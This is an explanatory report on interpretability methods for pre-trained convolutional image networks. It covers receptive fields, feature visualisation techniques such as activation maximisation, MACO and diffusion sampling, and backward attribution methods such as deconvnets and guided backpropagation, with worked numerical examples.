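# Visualising, diagnosing and disentangling the representations of pre-trained convolutional networks

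## What is inside a convolutional network, and what would count as interpreting it?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that recognises what is in an image by passing it through a stack of small numerical filters. The network applies each filter to a few pixels at a time, at every position in the image, and later filters work on the results of earlier ones. Researchers used CNNs to recognise written characters in the 1990s, and CNNs became widely used after a deep CNN won a contest to classify photographs in 2012. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in the filters, using a million or more labelled photographs, until the network's answers are mostly right. The makers of such a network can print every number in it and still be unable to tell what a given part responds to or why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain both.

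### From pixels to a label

An image enters the network as a grid of brightness values, or as three grids (red, green and blue) for a colour photograph. Each grid is called a channel. A filter, or kernel, is a smaller grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

Suppose a 3×3 picture has the rows 0 4 0, 0 4 0 and 0 4 4, where 0 is black and 4 is bright, and a 2×2 filter has −1 in both left-hand cells and +1 in both right-hand cells. In the top left corner, the filter covers 0 4 above 0 4, and the weighted sum is −0 + 4 − 0 + 4 = 8. One step to the right, it covers 4 0 above 4 0, which gives −8. The two lower positions give 8 and −4. These four numbers form the filter's 2×2 feature map. The large positive values mark the places where dark turns to bright from left to right, so the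 filter is a crude edge detector.

A rectifier (ReLU) then usually replaces every negative number with zero, which turns the map into 8 0 above 8 0. Pooling usually follows, and shrinks the map by summarising small patches. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each patch, here a single 8, which shows that there was an edge but not exactly where. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the rule for the width of the convolution's output. A filter of width k on an input of width i yields a map of width i − k + 1, which is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 in the example. With p zeros of padding on each side and a step (stride) of s pixels, the width is (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1.

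A layer applies many filters side by side, and each contributes one channel to the output. A filter in the next layer has a separate slice of weights for every incoming channel and sums over all of them, which is how it can respond to one kind of edge beside another. Below, "unit" means one channel of a layer, or one neuron where the layer has no spatial grid, and "activation" means the number a unit outputs for a given image or image position. (Some papers use "unit" for a single cell of a feature map.)

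VGG-16 shows how these pieces fit together. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it as "configuration D". A 224×224 colour image passes through thirteen convolutional layers of 3×3 filters. Five max-pooling steps each halve the grid's width and height, down to 7×7, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 512. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron has a weight for every incoming number. The classifier is the last of these layers, which has 1,000 neurons, one per category, together with a softmax function that turns their scores into probabilities.

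The network has 138 million weights, about 103 million of them in the first fully connected layer (7 × 7 × 512 × 4,096). Its convolutional layers contain 4,224 channels and produce about 13.5 million activations for one photograph, but only the network's 1,000 outputs have names.

### The part of the image behind a unit

An activation deep in the network depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. The theoretical receptive field is every pixel that could affect the activation, and it follows from the architecture. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, reproduces the recurrence for calculating its width. The width r starts at 1 at the unit and, working back towards the image, becomes s·r + (k − s) at each layer with kernel size k and stride s. Three 3×3 layers with stride 1 give widths of 3, 5 and 7. A 2×2 pooling step with stride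 2 doubles the width. For a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the theoretical receptive field is 196 pixels wide, most of the width of the image.

The region that in practice drives the unit is much smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it with occlusion. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, out of a pool of 200,000, and made about 5,000 copies of each, every copy with an 11×11 patch of random pixels in a different place. Where the patch changed the activation a lot, the covered pixels mattered. They then centred the resulting maps on the position of peak activation and averaged them. They did this for two networks of identical design, one trained on photographs of objects (ImageNet) and one on photographs of scenes (Places). Widths are in pixels:

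| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, ImageNet network | Measured, Places network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

At pool5 the measured square has about 13% of the theoretical area, but its size varies widely between units, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels if that is what the paper's ± means.

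Part of the reason is that pixels near the centre of the field reach a unit by more paths than pixels at the edge. With a single row of pixels and four layers of filters of width 2, all weights equal to 1, the top unit covers five pixels, which connect to it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that this pattern approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly, so the share of the field that matters shrinks as the network deepens. The proof covers networks without rectifiers and needs extra assumptions to extend to ReLU. Trained networks depart somewhat from the predicted pattern. In a network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the effective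 diameter was about 100 before training and about 150 after. Luo and colleagues measured it with gradients (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly), whereas Zhou and colleagues covered pixels up, and both found an effective width of roughly a third of the theoretical width.

One trap in the vocabulary: Simonyan and Zisserman write "effective receptive field" for what is here the theoretical one.

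This matters when interpreting a unit from the photographs that activate it. If someone crops those photographs to the unit's theoretical receptive field, most of what they see had little effect on the response, so they may label the unit "dog" when it responded to an ear.

### The networks, and the photographs they learned from

Four networks recur in this literature. One is AlexNet, an eight-layer network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, it cut the top-5 error (the share of images whose true label is missing from the network's five best guesses) from 26.2% to 15.3%. The 15.3% came from an ensemble of seven networks. A single network, which is what interpretability researchers normally study, reached about 18%.

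VGG-16 is the plain stack described above. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, has 22 layers with weights, according to *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It is built mainly from Inception modules, of which *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016) counts nine. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step in parallel, then joins their outputs into one set of channels. Units in the same GoogLeNet layer can therefore have receptive fields of different sizes.

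ResNet-50 adds shortcuts around blocks of layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), a block with input x outputs F(x) + x, where F is the computation done by the block's layers, so each block adds a correction to its input. In ResNet-50, F consists of a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution, and another 1×1 convolution that restores the number of channels (*Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors*, 2026). The shortcuts let training signals bypass layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

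All four learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs arranged by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. The annual contest used 1,000 categories, none of them a subcategory of another, with about 1.3 million training images. The organisers gathered the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check them. In the classification task, each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things, and the label does not include a location. Training rewards the network for predicting the right label, regardless of which pixels led to the prediction.

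"Pre-trained" means that someone has already run this training and the weights are available. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best networks, and reported that features from such a network, passed to a simple linear classifier, worked well on other datasets without further training of the network. "Frozen" means that the weights stay fixed while a researcher studies the network or attaches something to it. A researcher can still set a unit's activation to zero during a test, because this doesn't change the weights.

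None of these networks is close to the state of the art in 2026. Leading vision models are mostly transformers, which split an image into patches and use learned weights to combine information from all the patches in the representation of each one. Researchers have applied many of the methods for interpreting CNNs to transformers too. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys from 2023 and 2024 devoted to explaining transformers alone.

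### Units as axes, combinations as directions

VGG-16 has 512 activations at each position of its final 7×7 grid. We can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Each unit is an axis of this space, and a weighted combination of units is a direction. The activation along a direction is the weighted sum of the units' activations. For example, if a layer has two units with activations 3 and 4, the activation along the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

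Directions are part of how the network itself computes. A 1×1 filter, which Simonyan and Zisserman describe as a linear transformation of the input channels, takes such a weighted sum at each position, and larger filters do the same over several positions at once. This arithmetic does not require a meaningful property to line up with a single unit, although the rectifier gives single units some special standing because it acts on each one separately. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether meaningful properties correspond to single units or to other directions. Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are one reason to doubt that single units are always the right place to look.

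### Visualisation, diagnosis, disentanglement

*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) groups research on trained CNNs into visualising, diagnosing and disentangling their representations. It also covers networks built to be interpretable from the start. Wan and colleagues make the same distinction between "post-hoc" methods, which leave the trained model unchanged, and "self-interpretable" models. This report covers only post-hoc methods.

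Visualisation was meant to show the pattern that a unit responds to. Most methods synthesise the image that gives the unit its highest score (feature visualisation), while others turn a whole set of feature maps back into an image.

Zhang and Zhu use "diagnosis" for a looser collection of work on how a network arranges categories in its activation space, which image regions support an output, which tiny changes to the input flip the answer, and what blind spots and biases training has left behind. Their main example is a CNN that estimates face attributes. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed its score for "lipstick". The network was relying on other parts of the face, such as the eyes, whose appearance tended to correlate with lipstick in the training photographs. Diagnosis is meant to expose this kind of reliance, which a test set with the same correlation would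 not reveal.

A single filter in a high layer often responds to a mixture of patterns, such as the head and the tail of an animal. Disentanglement was meant to list the separate patterns in each filter, which of them occur together, and how they are positioned relative to one another in the image.

Visualisation, diagnosis and disentanglement overlap. Zhang and Zhu classify heat maps of important image regions as diagnosis but note that they resemble visualisation. They also call disentanglement the most thorough explanation of the three. That ranking warrants some caution, because the disentangling methods in that part of their survey all come from Zhang's own line of work, and they later concede that very few studies had yet discussed how to evaluate interpretability.

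### Plausible, predictive, or causal

A claim that a certain unit detects wheels can meet three different standards, and evidence that it meets one is often weak evidence that it meets the others.

The weakest standard is plausibility, which a unit meets if the pictures that activate it look like, say, wheels. Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit and asked them to name a common theme, then mark the segments that did not fit it. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the segments fitted. This agreement is better evidence than one researcher's impression. But apart from three control images per unit, included to catch careless workers, the workers saw only segments chosen because the unit responded strongly to them. A unit that responds strongly to wheels and half as strongly to clock faces would therefore get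 a perfect score.

Under a stricter standard, the interpretation must predict the unit's response to new images, including images with wheels that might not activate it and images of wheel-like things that might. The lipstick network's output had the right name because the name came from the training labels, but the name predicted the score badly when the mouth no longer matched the rest of the face.

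The causal standard concerns how changing a unit affects the network's output. If a unit detects wheels and the network uses it to recognise cars, then ablating it (setting its activation to zero) should lower the score for cars and leave the score for cats about the same. A unit can predict wheels perfectly and still fail this test, because later layers give it little weight or because other units carry the same information. Conversely, a researcher can show that ablating a unit lowers the network's accuracy on cars without knowing which images activate the unit.

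The two tests also have different practical requirements. Ablation needs only the frozen network and a set of labelled images. A fair test of prediction needs images that were not used to form the interpretation. If people make the predictions, it also needs enough people to distinguish insight from lucky guessing.

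## How can one make a picture of what a unit responds to?

One can picture what a unit responds to by searching a collection of photographs for those that activate it, or by starting from noise and gradually changing the pixels until the unit responds strongly. The photographs are real, but each contains many things besides the pattern the unit responds to. A synthesised image can leave those things out, but without precautions it looks like coloured static. Much of the research since 2009 has gone into preventing this, though stronger precautions make it harder to tell what the network contributed to the picture.

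### Photographs that activate the unit

To collect dataset examples, a researcher runs a large pool of images through the frozen network and records the unit's highest activation in each image, along with its position. The researcher then ranks the images by this activation and crops the top nine or so around the recorded positions to make a grid of patches.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that this method leaves open how many images to keep, how to work out what they have in common, and which part of each image caused the response. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. One can't tell from the photograph whether the grass contributes to the response, and the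 other eight images won't help if nearly every lawn mower in the pool stands on grass. The pool should also resemble the network's training images, which the researcher may not know.

A grid of only the top-ranked images also leaves out weaker activations. Nine images are the top 0.0007% of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, and nearly all the activations that later layers receive from the unit are weaker than these. The grid would miss the clock faces that half-activate the wheel unit imagined earlier. To include them, the researcher can divide the range from zero to the highest activation into, say, ten equal bands and draw a few images at random from each. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe this access to the whole range as a big advantage of dataset examples over optimisation, which usually yields one extremely positive example and, with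 some effort, a very negative one.

### Climbing the gradient

Erhan and colleagues also proposed the alternative, activation maximisation. (A later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), credits them with introducing the problem under that name.) Training adjusts the weights to suit a fixed set of images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

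1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and note the unit's activation.
3. Use backpropagation, the same calculation that training relies on, to find how a small change in each pixel would change the activation. These numbers are the gradient.
4. Move all the pixels a small step along the gradient, and repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising.

Raising the contrast can often push the activation up indefinitely, so the search needs a limit. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step, so that the sum of its squared pixel values stayed at a level typical of the dataset. Most later work subtracts a penalty instead and maximises

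a(x) − λR(x),

where x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

For a simple enough unit, the best image can be found without a search. Suppose the unit is a single filter without a rectifier, so that a(x) = w·x, the weighted sum of the pixels, and let R(x) = |x|², the sum of the squared pixel values. The gradient of w·x − λ|x|² is w − 2λx, which is zero only at x = w/(2λ). The best image is therefore the filter itself, with its contrast set by λ. For the edge detector with −1 in both left-hand cells and +1 in both right-hand cells, and with 0 standing for mid-grey, λ = 0.125 gives a best image with −4 on the left and 4 on the right, an edge from dark to bright. Its activation is 16 and its penalty is 0.125 × 64 = 8, so its score is 8. With λ = 0 there is no best image, because doubling the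 contrast always doubles the activation.

Deeper in the network, the gradient changes with the image, so there is no such formula, and the search may stop at different peaks from different starting points. Erhan and colleagues tested this on two older kinds of deep network, trained on 28×28 handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of photographs. They were surprised that most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. The pattern they found for one unit activated that unit much more than others. But with 20×20 patches, the search no longer led to a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

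In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to a CNN trained on ImageNet. They started from an image of zeros, maximised the score for a class minus λ|x|², and added the average training image to the result. The pictures were recognisable, though each often combined several aspects of the class.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score from before the softmax, because a probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the softmax gives the first a probability of 73%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises this to 99% without changing the first score. When they maximised the probability instead, the pictures were less clear. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from the scores, but suggest this may be because the softmax makes the optimisation harder.

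One can maximise the activation of a unit in a convolutional layer either at one position or across the whole feature map. Olah and colleagues mostly maximised it across the whole map, which can make the pattern appear many times in one picture. We learn nothing about the unit from this repetition.

### Why the plain search produces noise

The plain search, when run on a deep network trained on photographs, mostly produces high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to these patterns, although they don't occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues found that a long enough search also brings out some of what the unit really detects, but the high-frequency patterns dominate. They link these images to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

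Nobody fully understands where the patterns come from, but Olah and colleagues think that strides and pooling are an important part of the cause. If a filter of width 3 moves along a row two pixels at a time, its first three windows cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 are each in two windows, while pixels 4 and 6 are each in one. Alternate pixels therefore have twice as many connections to the next layer as their neighbours. In two dimensions, this gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, which gradient ascent adds to the image.

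The penalty |x|² can't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If we shuffle the pixels of a photograph into static, the penalty stays the same.

### Blurring, shaking and changing coordinates

One remedy is to penalise high frequencies directly, for example with total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0 4 0 4 has a total variation of 12, the row 0 0 4 4 has 4, and a uniform grey row has 0. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such regularisers to get clearer pictures of units at every layer. However, these penalties suppress real edges along with the noise. The row 0 0 4 4, for example, is a clean edge but is still penalised more than uniform grey. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges,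 helps somewhat.

A second remedy is to shift, rotate or scale the image slightly at random before each step, so that the search maximises the average activation over all these versions. A shift of one pixel is enough to misalign a checkerboard that lined up with the network's strides, but it leaves an ear recognisable. Even small movements suppress much of the noise. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

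The main technical contribution of Olah and colleagues was to adjust the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and orientations (its Fourier transform), and each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. In natural images, low frequencies have most of the energy. Olah and colleagues adjusted two numbers per wave, which together set its magnitude and phase, and multiplied both by a weight that falls as the frequency rises. Under plain gradient ascent the weight applies twice, once in the gradient and once when the numbers are turned back into an image, so a wave with weight 0.1 grows a hundred times more slowly than a wave with weight 1. High frequencies can still appear, but only if the gradient consistently strengthens them over many steps.

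The colour channels need similar treatment, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and ran the search over three uncorrelated mixtures of the colours instead of the channels themselves.

In principle, this change of coordinates leaves the peaks in place and affects only the route the search takes and which peak it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it just speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Judging by eye, they found the pictures much better, but they warn that a fair comparison is hard because each version needs its own settings.

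Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) used these techniques to make a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet. The article's short announcement describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns, and then parts of objects.

### Learned image generators

The penalties so far encode simple rules of thumb about photographs. Nguyen and colleagues replaced them with a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. It had been trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Its output had to resemble the original photograph, produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and be classified as real by another network that was being trained to tell generated images from real ones.

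To picture a unit, Nguyen and colleagues kept both networks frozen and changed only the code. They followed the gradient from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, so the search covered only images the generator could produce. They added a small penalty on the size of the code and kept each of its numbers within the range typical of real photographs. Codes from the first fully connected layer gave the best pictures, which looked almost real. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, perhaps because each number describes only a small area and nothing coordinates the numbers.

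The generator might draw a well-formed bird regardless of what the unit had learned. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them at random, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then used the same generator for all the class outputs. Outputs trained on ordinary photographs mostly gave coherent, sharp pictures with natural colours, while those trained on altered photographs gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail.

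This is good evidence that the generator doesn't erase large differences in what a unit has learned, but weaker evidence about fine detail, such as whether the feathers in a picture come from the unit or the generator. All three networks also shared CaffeNet's design, which suits the generator best. The generator worked well for an AlexNet trained on scenes, but the pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by how good the pictures looked, and they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable the picture was.

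In another experiment, they asked why the pictures for some classes showed a whole object and others only a blob of texture. They estimated that 31% of the training photographs of table lamps showed the object in a standard view, compared with 2% for school buses. They then moved the standard views from five of the classes that had produced blobs into separate classes and trained a new network. The pictures for the new classes showed whole objects, including a complete bus with wheels and windows, which indicated that the blobs had reflected the training data.

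Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum by the strength of their prior, the assumption about what images look like. A stronger prior makes the picture more realistic but makes it less clear what came from the network. Unregularised search is at the weak end, since it depends only on the network, and it produces noise. Dataset examples are at the strong end. They are perfectly realistic but full of things that merely accompany whatever activates the unit. Frequency penalties and random movements lie nearer the weak end, and learned generators lie nearer the strong end.

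Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor describes the images that the researcher was prepared to accept and doesn't depend on the unit. Choosing total variation for R, for example, amounts to assuming that smooth images are common.

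### Several pictures of one unit

A single picture shows one way to activate a unit, and there may be others. Nguyen and two co-authors had earlier tried starting the search from different photographs, with limited success according to Olah and colleagues, who instead optimise several pictures together and reward them for being different. Their diversity term compares pictures by texture. For each picture, it uses a table G with one entry for every pair of filters i and j in a layer:

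G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (response of filter i × response of filter j).

An entry is large when both filters respond strongly in the same places. To compute the diversity term, we add up the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of pictures and negate the sum. The search maximises this term together with the activation.

Suppose a layer has two filters and two positions. In picture A, filter 1 responds with 2 at the first position and all other responses are zero. In picture B, it responds with 2 at the second position instead. Both tables contain a 4 for the pair (1, 1) and zeros elsewhere, so their similarity is 1, the maximum. If filter 2 responds in picture C and filter 1 doesn't, the similarity between A and C is 0. Because moving a pattern around the frame doesn't reduce the similarity, the search has to find a different pattern.

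Adding the diversity term changed the interpretation of unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a. The ordinary picture showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all showed fur. Dataset examples broadly supported the fur interpretation, including a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. For unit 9 in layer mixed5a, the diverse pictures showed several kinds of ball. In other cases the pictures had no common theme. For example, one unit's pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

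The diversity term can introduce unrelated details because it pushes the pictures to differ. Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example, which is awkward because eyes had misled them about unit 143. The term can also blend types that a person would keep apart, such as footballs and golf balls. Olah and colleagues present selected units and don't count how often diverse pictures change an interpretation. Their fur example is convincing mainly because they checked it against photographs.

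### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

These techniques worked on GoogLeNet and VGG but helped much less with newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. On average, the pictures had far more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The method's weights slow the growth of high frequencies, but in these networks the gradient keeps strengthening them until they appear in the picture.

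Their own method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the magnitude of each wave in the synthesised image to its average over a large set of natural images. The search can change only the phases, a choice based on psychology experiments which suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The method needs no λ, because there is no penalty to balance, and it halves the number of quantities to optimise. Fixing every magnitude also fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, so the limit that Erhan and colleagues imposed on the whole image holds separately for each frequency. Fel and colleagues still add noise and random crops, but they need only 256 steps, compared with the 2,560 that Olah and colleagues used.

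MACO also produces a mask. The search already computes the gradient for every pixel, and averaging these gradients over all the steps shows which areas it changed most. The mask can fade out the rest of the picture.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over plain pixels, using 500 pictures of ImageNet classes. They measured plausibility as the distance between a picture and real photographs of its class in the network's own activations, so lower is better. On a ResNet, the score was 1,248 for MACO, 1,837 for the Fourier method and 1,933 for plain pixels. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares a whole set of pictures with a set of photographs, was nearly the same for MACO (313) and the Fourier method (318). These two methods differed most clearly when six other classifiers labelled the pictures. Depending on the classifier, 82% to 97% of the MACO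 pictures were assigned the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier pictures.

The first two measures give higher scores to pictures that resemble photographs, and MACO copies part of that resemblance directly from photographs. This gives it less of an advantage on the third measure, recognition by other networks, but all three measures apply only to class outputs, so they can't assess pictures of units in the middle of a network. When Fel and colleagues removed the mask, the crops and the noise one after another, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7 but the pictures became less natural on both resemblance measures, so making a picture more natural can reduce how strongly it activates the unit. They concede that a picture may have to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal something important, such as a spurious cue. A unit that responds to fine, regular stripes would be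 a hard case for MACO, because an average photograph has little energy at that frequency.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) later used MACO to synthesise an image that activated the six units contributing most to a prediction, then checked whether the network put this image in the same class as the original photograph. It did in 92% of cases for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but in only 11% for a vision transformer. The transformer's figure rose to 99% when the original units were replaced with components from a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few components. The ResNet result is not very surprising, since the six units were chosen for favouring that class. The transformer's failure with its original units shows that constraining the image can't help much when single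 units are the wrong thing to visualise.

### Sampling images instead of seeking the best one

Zhou, Luo and colleagues question the search for a maximum itself. They propose to describe how the distribution of natural images would have to change for the unit's average activation to reach a chosen level m, and to change it as little as possible otherwise. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from the new distribution q, where p is the distribution of natural images. The solution is

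q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z,

where β depends on m and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 this is just the natural images, and a larger β gives more weight to images with high activations.

Suppose 90% of images leave a unit at 0, 9% contain clock faces and give an activation of 2, and 1% contain wheels and give 4. With β = 1.5, the new shares are 13%, 27% and 60%. A sample of twenty images would probably contain both wheels and clock faces, with wheels in the majority. If we instead keep every image above a threshold, a threshold of 1 gives a set with 90% clock faces, and a threshold of 3 gives only wheels. Zhou, Luo and colleagues prove more generally that when strong responses are rare, most of the images that pass a threshold pass it narrowly, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

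They also object that the single most probable image can be very atypical. An image has far more than 1,000 numbers, but even for 1,000 independent numbers that each follow the standard bell curve, the most probable combination is all zeros, while a typical draw lies about 32 units away (the square root of 1,000).

The idea has a precedent in the 2009 report. Besides maximising activations, Erhan and colleagues fixed one unit of a deep belief network at 1 and let the network generate images. They observed that people must decide which examples fit the feature that maximisation produces, or what the examples produced by sampling have in common. Sampling required a network that can generate images, which a classifier cannot. Zhou, Luo and colleagues use a separate diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image over many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the finished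 image, and the gradient of the activation shifts the result slightly towards a stronger response.

They tested this on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model, using 100 randomly chosen components from a variant of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model by adjusting its text prompt. All three methods targeted similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clear their shared meaning was. The raters were not told which method had made the pictures.

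| | MACO | DiffExplainer | Sampling (Zhou, Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Automatic image quality score (QualiCLIP) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Clarity, human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

A gain of one point on a four-point scale is large, but the panel had only four people, and they didn't rate dataset examples, which take the least computation. Sampling is also slower than MACO and needs more memory. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a prior of natural images favours natural-looking explanations and may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. The matched activations show that the sampled pictures drive the component, but not which part of each picture does so. If a realistic generator draws a lawn mower on grass, for example,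 the picture doesn't show whether the component responds to the mower or the grass.

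## Can a response be traced back to the pixels behind it?

When a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, we can try to find out whether the mower or the grass caused the response by working backwards from the activation, layer by layer, to the pixels. The resulting pictures often look convincing, but some methods of doing this produce nearly the same picture when the network's weights are random.

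### Three ways back through a rectifier

The simplest method computes the gradient once, for a real photograph, and displays it as a gradient map, in which the pixels with the largest gradients stand out. Activation maximisation follows the same quantity to build an image. Simonyan and colleagues made gradient maps for class scores in 2013.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a deconvolutional network (deconvnet) instead. They ran a photograph through the network, set every activation in a layer to zero except the one they wanted to explain, and sent that one back towards the pixels. At each layer, the deconvnet approximately reverses the pooling, applies a rectifier, and then applies the layer's filters, flipped. Max pooling can't be reversed exactly, so they recorded the position of each maximum on the forward pass in "switches". If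 a patch has 1 and 5 in its top row and 0 and 2 in its bottom row, pooling keeps the 5, and the deconvnet later returns the signal to the top right cell.

Apart from the rectifier, this is the same arithmetic as backpropagation, as Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, pointed out. They proposed a third method, guided backpropagation, which combines the other two rules. Suppose a rectifier received 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and the signals coming back from the layer above are −4, 5 and 6:

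| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal from the layer above | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient passes back | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvnet passes back | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation passes back | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The gradient passed back through a rectifier is zero where the rectifier's input was negative, because a small change to that input has no effect on the output. The deconvnet uses the sign of the backward signal instead, and sets that signal to zero where it is negative. Guided backpropagation sets the signal to zero if either the input or the backward signal is negative.

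The −4 means that raising the first value would lower the unit's activation. Springenberg and colleagues removed such signals to keep only what pushes the activation up. This made the pictures much sharper, but neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient, so it is less clear what a bright pixel means.

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max pooling, so it had no switches. For its higher layers, the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They then added max pooling to the trained network to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. Since switches record positions in a particular photograph, this suggests that much of what a deconvnet picture shows comes from that photograph.

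### What Zeiler and Fergus saw in an AlexNet-type network

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network closely modelled on AlexNet and, for a random selection of units, projected the nine strongest activations back to the pixels. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 units responded to parts that were more specific to a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 units responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. For one unit in layer 5, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed grass in the background.

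They also looked at the first two layers of the original AlexNet design. The first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between, and the second-layer pictures contained artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.1% in their replication of AlexNet to 16.5%.

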